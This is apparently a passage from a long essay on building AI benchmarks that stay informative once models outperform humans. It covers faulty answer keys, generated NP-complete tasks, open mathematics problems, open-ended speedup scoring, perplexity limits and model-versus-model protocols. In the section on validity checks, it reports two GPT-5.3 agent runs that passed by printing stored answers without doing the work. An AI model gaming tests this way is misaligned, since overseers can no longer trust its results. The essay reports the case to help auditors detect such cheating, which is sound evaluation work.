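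Fourth, difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or impossible one. An engineer can settle this for ordinary tasks by attempting them, but no engineer can do these. A designer can try rewriting the request to make every requirement explicit without hinting at the method. If the success rate then jumps from 0% to 80%, the wording was the obstacle. If it stays at zero, the task may be hard or impossible, and the experiment doesn't show which.

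Formal tools such as proof checkers reduce these problems, but Marro and colleagues point out that someone still has to understand the tool and confirm that its input is well specified. For example, a proof checker can establish that a booking program never pays the same refund twice, given a formal definition of "the same refund", but a person has to check that the definition matches what the business meant.

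### When the answer key makes more mistakes than the model

Direct evidence shows that answer keys can fail while people can still do the tasks. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for the hardest problems they could devise whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Many adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem requires adapting the equations for a five-dimensional black string, a stretched-out kind of black hole, to four dimensions and solving them numerically. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

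With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the key. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, whose solutions turned out to contain subtle errors, and Astra's answer was right in each case. After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the key now accepts each convention the models used.

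The experts could correct their solutions once they knew where to look, so they were capable of solving the problems. The answer key had errors because one person's solution to a long calculation is sometimes wrong. These errors matter more as models improve, for the same reason that broken tasks make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures. If the key is wrong on 6% of the problems and the model is wrong on a different 2%, three-quarters of the disagreements come from errors in the key.

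Investigating disagreements can't reveal an error that the answer key and the model share. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely, so Astra's 98% could be slightly too high.

Older physics benchmarks have far more errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Auditors for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 of its physics questions on which the grader had rejected a model's answers. They attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Removing the 86 faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. The higher score is probably somewhat generous, because faulty questions were removed only from among the failures. The reviewers also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers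 condensed matter.

Programming contests seem to avoid most such errors because several people usually solve each problem beforehand and hundreds of contestants then look for mistakes. A benchmark designer can do part of this by having a second expert solve each task without seeing the first solution. This roughly doubles the cost of the answer key, and two experts who learned the method from the same paper may still make the same mistake.

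### Whether a task needs a human solver

People disagree about how much these failures matter. One view is that expert judgment is the scarce input in benchmark building. Once models have solved most tasks, only the hardest still distinguish one model from another, and few people are good enough to write tasks that hard. Writing replacements gets more expensive as models improve. Private companies will also invest too little, because everyone benefits from a valid benchmark but its producer captures only part of the value.

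The opposing view is that requiring tasks to be solvable by humans was never fair. In chess, for example, the best engines have been too strong for human players for many years, yet people still rank them by having them play each other.

A program can check formal proofs without a human or model judging them, much as the rules of chess determine who won a game. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) use this approach in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, which introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark where models write, check and complete proofs in very simple formal notation. ProofGrid includes tasks that none of the tested models solved. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider a benchmark useful as long as it separates weak, average and strong models, a standard that doesn't refer to human performance. On one proof-writing task, the older models GPT-4.1 and Gemini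 2.5 Pro scored 35% and 94%, although they were only 3.4 points apart on MATH 500, a set of competition problems.

The physics results only partly support the view that expert judgment is what's scarce. With web access, the experts' problems separated the weaker agents, which solved 34, 27 and 21 of the 50, but did not reliably separate the two best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and Astra solved those and three more. If two equally good agents differed on three problems, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time. Without web access, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra tied at 46.

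The one problem that nobody solved, the curve and its equation, is also the most debatable, since Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution plays somewhat on the terms in the question. The hardest item in the set is therefore poor evidence about which agent is better. It took experts to work out which of the disputed answers were right and to recognise that this question was odd. Their judgment seems hardest to replace when deciding what a question means and whether its answer is correct, even when a model can do the calculation.

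The chess precedent also has limits. In chess, the rules determine who has won and the opponent makes the game difficult, so nobody has to write a task or an answer key. For a software benchmark, someone has to specify what the program should do. Designers can rank models on tasks that no person has solved if a program can reliably check the result, as with a formal proof or the running time of correct code. But if people have to judge the result, the benchmark is still limited by how well they can judge it, even if nobody has to solve the task.

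Models can be ranked on tasks no human can solve, but a ranking gives less information than a score with a human reference. A chess engine rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against it. Adding 1,000 points to every engine's rating would change none of these predictions, so the ratings have no connection to human play unless the pool includes people or engines that have played people. Old models can serve as fixed points in the same way and keep scores comparable from year to year. But we can't use them to determine how many hours of an engineer's work a new task represents, or whether a score of zero means the model failed or the task was impossible.

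Safety thresholds depend on that missing connection to human work. Anthropic asked its researchers whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level colleague. Knowing that one model beats another 76% of the time would not have helped them answer.

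## Building tasks that need no human solver

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A finished sudoku takes a couple of minutes to check, even if it took an hour to solve. This lets designers build tasks that no person has to solve. They can generate a problem from an answer they already have, or pose an unsolved problem and use a program to check any proposed solution. They can also score a quantity such as speed, which can keep rising after a model beats every human.

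### Problems built around a known answer

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A designer can therefore choose two primes, publish their product and keep the primes as the answer key. For example, 10,007 and 10,009 give 100,160,063. Someone who divided this number by every prime in turn would fail 1,229 times before reaching 10,007, while checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. Longer primes usually make the task harder without adding work for the designer.

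Longer numbers aren't always harder to factor, though. These two primes are so close together that their product is one less than a square number, 10,008². Anyone who notices this can immediately find both factors, because n² − 1 always equals (n − 1)(n + 1). A generator that picked such pairs would produce easy problems of any length.

*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces NPPC, a benchmark built from 25 well-known NP-complete problems. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in a time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for everything in NP, and nobody has found one. An example is finding a route that visits every city on a list and is no longer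 than a given length. Finding such a route can take an enormous search, but checking one takes little more than adding up the distances.

For each problem, NPPC has one function that generates examples from settings such as the number of variables and another that checks solutions. The generator ensures that each example has at least one solution, and the checker accepts any valid solution. Models have to produce a solution because they could guess a yes-or-no answer.

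In the NP-complete problem 3SAT, the solver must make every statement in a list true by setting variables to true or false. Each statement has a form like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A simple way to guarantee a solution is to choose a secret setting first, write random statements, and discard those that the setting makes false, on average one in eight.

However, this simple method leaks the answer. On average, 12 of every 21 entries (57%) in the remaining statements agree with the secret setting. If the list is long enough, a solver can recover most of the setting by counting whether each variable appears more often as true or as false. Designers who plant answers have to look for such traces, because solving the problems the intended way won't reveal them.

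Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems because a program can generate them at any level of difficulty, they are hard to solve but easy to check, and they have many practical uses, such as planning routes. A model that can run code will write the fast algorithm if a problem has one, and a grader that can't check solutions quickly fails on large examples. Raising the difficulty pushed the scores of leading models from early 2025 below 10%. DeepSeek-R1 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini on most of the problems. As the problems grew, the models wrote longer reasoning, then shorter reasoning again on the hardest ones.

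Newer models have replaced all of those tested, but the question of what such a score measures remains. A large 3SAT problem requires the same ideas as a small one, but more searching and bookkeeping. Suppose a model without tools gets each step right 99.9% of the time. It will complete 100 steps without an error in about 90% of its attempts, but 5,000 steps in less than 1%, so its score falls sharply on larger problems even though its reasoning at each step is just as good.

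A model with tools can write a search program or call an existing solver, and its score then depends on the solver and the computing time. NP-completeness describes how the hardest examples behave as they grow, so it doesn't make every example that fits into a prompt hard, although Yang and colleagues argue that NP-complete problems remain intractable even with specialised tools. Large differences in solver speed can also produce small differences in the size of problem solved. If the search time doubles with each extra variable, a program that searches a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables.

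Generated problems are useful when the designer wants to measure search or long stretches of careful bookkeeping. They are less informative about engineering, where much of the difficulty is working out what someone wants. MirrorCode applies the same idea to more realistic work by taking the correct outputs from the original program before any model starts.

### Unsolved problems with a program that checks solutions

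A designer can also set problems that nobody has solved, provided that a program can recognise a correct answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of such problems in mathematics, most of which require finding a specific object. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid filled with 1 and −1 so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A program can check a proposed grid in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. But there are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill the grid, too many to try them all.

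According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board sorted them into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Epoch AI tests each checking program on related problems with known solutions. Some programs accept strong evidence instead of proof. For example, experts believe that factoring certain large numbers within a short time limit would require a mathematical breakthrough, so a model that did it would almost certainly have found something new, even without a proof that its method always works.

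The first problem in the set that AI solved was a conjecture published in 2019 by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it and failed, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI later decided the problem was not notable enough and removed it. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page records further solutions in August 2026. A team of three people and Claude found the Hadamard matrix, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. Another team solved the inverse Galois problem for the Mathieu group M23, which concerns the symmetries of polynomials. One team member thought it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's, so Epoch AI marked that problem as solved by humans.

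A month later, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and relabelled several. It suggests counting these problems as solved by AI if an analysis needs a yes-or-no answer. The number of problems solved by AI therefore depends partly on a rule for assigning credit, which a benchmark with fully automatic runs doesn't need.

Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, because a later solution would no longer be a discovery. Two models released six months apart therefore face different sets, and the later one can't earn credit for the Hadamard matrix. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores for individual models. The set is a weak way to rank models, but it provides what Epoch AI calls a "denominator". News reports cover the problems that AI solves, while a list fixed in advance also shows how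 many it has failed to solve.

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is before someone solves it. There is no human completion time to use, and the four tiers are based on how much mathematicians would care about a solution, not how much work it would take. A problem may have been open for 30 years because it is very hard or because few people have tried it.

Some of the problems may have no solution. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable, or 5 to 20 of the 50 in the set at the end of July 2026. Like broken programming tasks, unsolvable problems will make up a growing share of the failures as models improve, but an auditor can't identify them by comparing a request with its tests. Epoch AI has removed two problems because the checking programs might have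 missed correct solutions, and another because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample exists.

A related set, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, does give each model a percentage, based on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models have to write their proofs in the formal language Lean so that a computer can check them. Every model gets the same problems, the same software and, by default, $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that a model might find a proof and still fail because it also has to translate the proof into Lean.

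### Will the open problems run out?

AI systems and people resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in the six months to early December 2026, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The Riemann hypothesis was among them. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. Of these, 63% were full solutions and 27% settled special cases.

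About 3,600 of the 4,000 problems were still untouched after this, so open problems will not run out soon. But if each new model dealt with only 9% of what the previous one left, half of the list would be gone after seven models. Stronger models will probably solve a larger share, although the remaining problems will also be harder on average.

A benchmark also needs open problems that have resisted serious attempts, since otherwise a solution proves little. Mathematicians can pose new questions as quickly as models answer old ones, but new questions have no record of failed attempts. The 2026 results therefore use up the most valuable part of the supply, which took decades to accumulate.

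The supply also depends on the type of checker. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which are often concrete objects that a custom program can test. Most of the others were general proofs, which a benchmark can check automatically only if they are written in a language like Lean. Of all the results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. As models get better at writing these proofs, more problems become usable for benchmarks, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Epoch AI avoided Lean in its Open Problems set because it wanted to include problems that are hard to formalise and to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs, but it expects Lean to become more important in benchmarks.

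Solving some open problems means setting a new record, such as finding a curve with more points of a certain kind than any known example. After someone breaks the record, the designer can ask for a better one. Epoch AI keeps testing models on these new targets but doesn't count the targets as official entries, because few people have tried to beat the new record.

### Scores with room above the human result

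In many engineering tasks, such as making a program faster, a better result is always welcome. A benchmark can score the program's speed instead of whether it is fast enough. Such a score is open-ended, meaning it can keep rising after a model beats the human reference. Epoch AI points out that these tests stay relevant even if AI does all the work, because someone will still want to use fewer resources.

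ALE-Bench uses 40 programming contests in which contestants try to find the best solution they can, and places each model's result on the scale of human contest performance. AlgoTune has models speed up numerical programs and compares their versions with a reference program. SWE-fficiency gives an agent a real repository and a slow workload. The agent has to find what makes the workload slow, and the benchmark compares its speedup with that of an expert's patch.

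*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no expert solution. Its 32 tasks come from scientific programs and supercomputing competitions. Each gives the agent a working program, a workload, the rules for a correct output and eight hours to make the program faster. In one task, the program simulates the flow of air around a wing section, and it has to complete all 250 steps and save five full snapshots of the flow. The agent can test its version as often as it likes on public inputs. Afterwards, a hidden checker rebuilds the program and runs it on inputs the agent hasn't seen, such as other wind speeds and angles.

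The score for each task is the share of the original running time that the agent saved, or zero if the output is wrong. A correct program that runs twice as fast scores 50%. Liu and colleagues tested 16 agents, whose average scores ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%. Checking only correctness would have hidden most of these differences, since every agent got at least 26 of the 32 programs right. GPT-6.1 Terra got all 32 right but scored 37.9%, while Kimi K3 got 28 right and scored 42.5%.

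The results give only a partial ranking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the rest, but below them, the gap between each agent and the next was no larger than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Rerunning the same agent can also change its score by several points.

The scoring formula also affects which model ranks first. The share of time saved approaches 100% as programs get faster, so going from 10 to 20 times the original speed adds only 5 percentage points. Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4% and Opus 5.5 scored 59.4%, but Opus had a slightly larger geometric mean speedup, at 3.94 times against 3.83. This was despite its provider's safety system stopping three of its runs, which counted as failures.

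### Why a higher pass mark is not enough

Dong and colleagues used ALE-Bench to show how much information a pass mark discards. They scored the published runs of 145 models in two ways. When scored by contest performance, the top ten models formed three statistical tiers. When a problem counted as passed if the model did at least as well as the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten formed a single tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, but the pass mark did not record by how much.

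Raising the pass mark only shifts the range of ability that a test can measure. Suppose four models typically score 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 points on a task. With a pass mark of 800, they all pass. With a mark of 1,700, they split into two pairs. With a mark of 2,200, only the best one passes, and the test can't tell the other three apart. No single mark separates all four models, but their point scores do.

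The same thing happened with the real models, which Dong and colleagues divided into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. When they required models to match the contest winner, the later top ten split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task. A pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models left the later top ten in one tier. Setting a different pass mark for each task didn't help either. Using six pass marks per task did separate the later models, because it roughly measures how well each model did, and a continuous score measures this more finely.

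Some existing tests measure a suitable quantity and then discard it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a database query. The test measures the running time but reports only whether it met a threshold. Dong and colleagues found 18 such tasks among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reran 13 of them with tests that also printed the measured quantity. On a task about investment portfolios, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Opus and 1.3 times for the other two. The 156 runs cost about $115 in total.

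### Deriving the log-ratio score

Speedups on different tasks are hard to average. A badly written program might run 100 times faster after an hour's work, while a 20% gain on a well-tuned program can be an achievement. Dong and colleagues therefore compare each result with a baseline and a strong human or expert reference for the same task. Let J be the measured quantity, where higher is better, and let J_base and J_ref be its values for the baseline and the reference.

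They derive the form of the score from two requirements. First, it should not depend on the unit, so that measuring in seconds or minutes makes no difference. The score must therefore be a function f of the ratio x = J/J_base. Second, successive improvements should add up. If one change makes a program x times as fast and another makes the result y times faster again, the total credit should be the sum of the two:

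f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions with this property have the form f(x) = k log x. Giving the reference a score of 1 fixes k at 1/log(J_ref/J_base), so the score is

s = log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)

Suppose the baseline speed is 1× and the expert reached 4×. A model that reaches 2× scores log 2/log 4 = 0.5, and one that reaches 8× scores log 8/log 4 = 1.5. Each doubling adds 0.5 to the score, whatever the starting speed. Dong and colleagues set negative scores to 0 and cap the score at 3. The table compares this score with an uncapped linear score, which also gives the baseline 0 and the expert 1, and with the share of time saved, as in Accelerate Bench.

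| Speed | Log-ratio score | Linear score | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2× | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4× (expert) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 8× | 1.5 | 2.33 | 0.88 |
| 64× | 3 | 21 | 0.98 |
| 128× | 3 (capped from 3.5) | 42.33 | 0.99 |

With a linear score, a few very high results can dominate the average. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks would account for 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score. Scoring by the share of time saved has the opposite problem, because it barely distinguishes very fast programs from each other.

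The requirement that improvements add up is still a choice. It gives the same credit for cutting a running time from 60 seconds to 30 as for cutting it from 2 seconds to 1. That is sensible for measuring skill, but a user waiting for the program might reasonably prefer a score based on the number of seconds saved.

The cap limits how much any one task can add to the average, which with 40 tasks is 3/40, or 0.075. Without the cap, a model that doubled the speed on one SWE-fficiency task would score about 693, because the expert speedup on that task is just 1.001×. Dong and colleagues recommend leaving out tasks whose reference barely beats the baseline. If many runs hit the cap, they treat the reference as too weak and replace it. Only 4% of runs on ALE-Bench hit the cap.

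The cap also keeps the score from being fully open-ended, since two models that both reach it will tie. The designer then needs a better reference, which a model may have to supply. In some tasks, physical limits will eventually stop progress too, since a program can't finish in less time than it takes to read its input.

To keep scores comparable over time, Dong and colleagues give each baseline and reference program a date and measure both again on the machine that runs the test. In a trial, they split ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, then reran three reference agents to put both halves on one scale. This was nearly as accurate as rerunning every old model.

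### The need for a strict validity check

A program can cheat by skipping the work and printing a stored answer, which makes it very fast. In a pass/fail test, cheating earns the same credit as an honest pass, but with an open-ended score it can earn up to three times as much as matching the expert. Dong and colleagues therefore multiply the score by 1 if the result passes a strict validity check and by 0 if it fails. In their Terminal-Bench rerun, two runs by a GPT-5.3 agent passed by cheating. Both stood out once the measured quantities were visible, so recording these quantities can also help an auditor find cheating.

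Designers have to decide what counts as the same result. In one Accelerate Bench task, an ordinary compiler setting that tailors a program to its processor changed 662 of 868 output values because it altered rounding. A check has to allow harmless differences like these without accepting programs that skip part of the calculation. Liu and colleagues tested their checks on two tasks with 14 prepared programs. The six valid programs passed and the eight invalid ones failed, including one that left out the second of two required solutions. They did not run this test on the other 30 tasks.

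Timing needs a similar control. When Liu and colleagues ran the unmodified programs for all 32 tasks, measured speeds ranged from 0.923 to 1.017 times the baseline, although the true value was 1. Differences of a few percent between two agents on one task therefore mean little.

### Where the extra credit made no difference

Dong and colleagues applied their approach to every benchmark they found with suitable published data, including METR's tasks and MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They used a capped linear score for MLE-bench because many competition results have no natural zero.

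| Benchmark | Human or expert reference | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers in the top ten, pass/fail | Tiers in the top ten, open-ended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Median contestant | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | Reference program | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (7 models) | Expert's patch | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | Gold medal | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | Human performance | 3.7% | 3 | No data above the reference |

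Giving extra credit for results better than the reference clearly helped only on ALE-Bench, where the pass mark no longer separated the models. On AlgoTune, it added a tier, but the top five models remained close together. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit for results below the expert's was more useful than extra credit for results above it. On MLE-bench, the extra credit removed a tier because a few extreme competition results made the averages noisier. The case against raising the pass mark therefore depends mainly on ALE-Bench, which has 40 tasks.

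Many programming tasks also have no quantity to score. A bug, for example, is either fixed or not. Dong and colleagues examined 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found none whose test compares a measurement with a threshold. Open-ended scores can extend benchmarks for optimisation work, but measuring bug fixing or the ability to follow vague requests still requires another method.

### Perplexity

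Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it needs no tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To test it, researchers take text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss.

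When a model is tested on predicting text, the text itself is the answer key, so nobody has to solve or check anything, and the model can keep improving long after it predicts text better than any person. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed in November that AI developers adopt perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. He also suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

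OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on unseen code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

But perplexity can miss large gains in capability, as the earlier part of the curve shows. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that time, the best scores rose from about 2% on SWE-bench to about 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, particularly reinforcement learning, whose effects perplexity doesn't measure.

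In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss can be a poor guide to general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises the evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the index (137 against 149).

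Kaplan's second objection is that developers can move the number by changing the training data or the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A very capable model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still do its work without that letter, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. A limit would give developers a reason to make the score look bad, whereas they normally want benchmark scores to look good.

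The third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous than better pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would remain possible under such a limit. Across 19 models with downloadable weights, scores at equal perplexity still rose 6.9 index points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year by which the best such models improved. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress less because companies would put more effort into methods the limit doesn't cover.

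Comparing companies is also difficult, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Outsiders can compare how fast the two loss curves fall, but not their levels. Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low that floor is.

Perplexity has no human ceiling, but it doesn't show what a model can do. Researchers still need tasks to determine the loss at which models become able to rebuild a large program or find a security flaw. Even the capability index that Kaplan and Ivanov use to judge perplexity is built from benchmark scores.

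## Letting models set and criticise each other's tasks

When people can no longer write tasks that are hard enough, designers can let the models write them. Each model tries to solve the others' tasks, and designers rank the models by the results. As in chess, the difficulty comes from the opponents, so it should rise as the models improve.

In 1535, the mathematicians Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) recount this contest in *MathDuels*, for which they ran a similar one among 19 models. Each model wrote 30 problems and attempted everyone else's. Of the problems written by the two strongest newcomers, 27.6% were too hard for at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8.0% of those written by the other 17 models. The problems got harder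 as stronger models joined, although 39% of all the problems were solved by every solver.

The method still needs a judge to decide which answer is right when an author and a solver disagree. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which threw out 11 of the 570 problems. GPT-5.4 also ranked first as a solver, so its own mistakes could have become official answers. It reviewed only problems with a disagreement, so any mistake shared by the author and every solver would have gone unchecked.

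### Ruling on one error at a time

Marro and colleagues, who listed the four conditions under which ordinary benchmarks fail, designed a protocol in which nobody has to mark a whole answer, because a single error is often easy to check. Suppose an answer depends on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A critic only has to point to that case, and a judge who knows no number theory can confirm it. In software, a critic could supply an input that makes the program fail.

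The protocol has six steps:

1. A model, the author, writes a question and its own full answer.
2. Every other model may object that the answer is wrong, that it leaves out steps a checker would need, or that the question is unclear or contradictory. One valid objection removes the question.
3. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, the author wins.
4. The author either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or names a specific error or gap.
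5. The two models may debate the objection for up to five turns each.
6. A panel of the remaining models rules on that objection alone. If the panel disagrees, a human decides.

The author wins if the judges uphold the objection, and the answerer wins if they reject it. The judges reject the objection even when the answer is wrong, if it is wrong for a different reason from the one the author gave. If they find at this stage that the question is faulty, nobody wins and the question no longer counts.

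### From verdicts to ratings

Marro and colleagues turn the wins and losses into ratings with an item response model:

P(success) = σ(b − a − d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here b is the strength of the model that answers. The author's strength, a, is higher if other models often fail its questions and it spots their errors. The question's difficulty relative to the author's typical question is d, which is positive for harder questions. If b = 1.5, a = 0.4 and d = 0.3, then b − a − d = 0.8 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. On an easier question by the same author, with d = −0.3, it is about 80%.

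The model that writes a question gets one rating for both writing hard questions and finding errors in answers, because the results can't separate the two skills. When it accepts an answer, the question may have been easy, or the model may have missed an error.

### Eight models and 352 questions

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in 44 areas of mathematics. Each model was asked to write one question per area, 352 in all, and had up to five tries to make each one valid. The four strongest models succeeded in every area, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. The other seven models then attempted each of the 271 valid questions, and the answering models won 65% of the 1,897 results. Designing a whole evaluation is harder still, and METR's researchers recently rated newer models as borderline at it.

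The models settled most disputes themselves. Authors objected to 618 answers, and the panels upheld 566 of these objections and passed 44 to humans. The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tools, including language models. Their work took about 90 hours.

The answerers' ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics contests. Four of the eight models scored over 80% on every contest and the other four scored under 30%, so a method that separated these two groups and ordered the models within each at random would reach an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol can tell strong models from weak ones, but provides little evidence that it can rank the strong ones.

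The ratings predict new results well. After Marro and colleagues fitted them to four-fifths of the data, the ratings correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on unseen questions, compared with 65% for always guessing that the answerer would win.

Marro and colleagues tested whether judges can be weaker than the models they judge by replacing the human judges with each model in turn. The rankings barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.98, even when GPT-3.5 was the judge. But humans had decided only 44 disputes over answers, about 2% of the results, so even a poor judge could not have changed the ranking much.

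A comparison with GPT-5.4, which was stronger than all eight models, is better evidence. GPT-5.4 rated only 15.7% of GPT-3.5's answers as correct, but agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's verdicts on other models' answers. Across the eight models, the share of answers GPT-5.4 rated as correct ranged from 16% to 99%, while its agreement with their verdicts stayed between 88% and 96%. Finding errors seems easier than avoiding them, although a weak judge can also reach high agreement if most answers are plainly right or wrong.

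### What the experiment leaves untested

Marro and colleagues designed the protocol for tasks beyond human understanding, but the human judges could understand the tasks they were given. One of GPT-4o's questions, for example, was a standard exercise for graduate students, a proof about quotients of Lie groups. GPT-3.5 judging GPT-5.2 is only a loose stand-in for a person judging a superhuman model, because both models had learned the same kind of mathematics. A future model might object to a step that uses ideas no person has met, and then even a dispute about one line could be too hard for a person to judge.

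An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions. It found contradictions in 160 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the protocol misses fewer errors as models improve, but strong models that make the same mistake would also agree with each other.

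The rules also give authors a reason to object to every answer. An author loses if it accepts an answer, and does no worse if it objects and the judges reject the objection. In the experiment, authors still accepted about two-thirds of the answers. If developers trained models to do well on the benchmark, false objections could multiply, and the human judges would probably have to settle far more than 44 disputes. A small penalty for each rejected objection would reduce this risk.

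### Programs that compete

A game avoids disputes about correctness because its rules determine the winner. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had models write programs that play against each other. The six games include poker and one in which the programs control snakes that try to outlast each other on a grid.

A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, both models get up to 30 turns to edit their code, and then the programs compete. The models can read detailed logs of past games but not the opponent's code, and nothing carries over between rounds except what they have written into their own files. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments, or 25,200 rounds.

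Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall Elo rating, 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360. A lead of 29 points means Sonnet should win about 54% of its tournaments against GPT-5. The order depended heavily on the game. Sonnet came first at Core War, where programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer, and fourth at poker, while GPT-5's placings were the reverse. An overall rating therefore depends on which games the designers include, much as an ordinary benchmark score depends on the choice of tasks.

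The ratings also did not show how the models compared with people. The top-rated model, Sonnet 4.5, failed to win a single round against a program written by a human expert. Yang and colleagues then built two ladders of human-written programs, with 58 opponents for one game and 264 for another. A model has to beat each opponent before it meets the next, and no model reached the top. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, but running them against the same fixed opponents could show how much they have improved.

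CodeClash needs no answer key, and a program can't win by persuading a judge. But it tests only work that designers can turn into a contest. Its programs are smaller and more self-contained than most real software, and winning at poker shows little about whether a model can repair a payment system without breaking anything else.

### Questions that divide the other models

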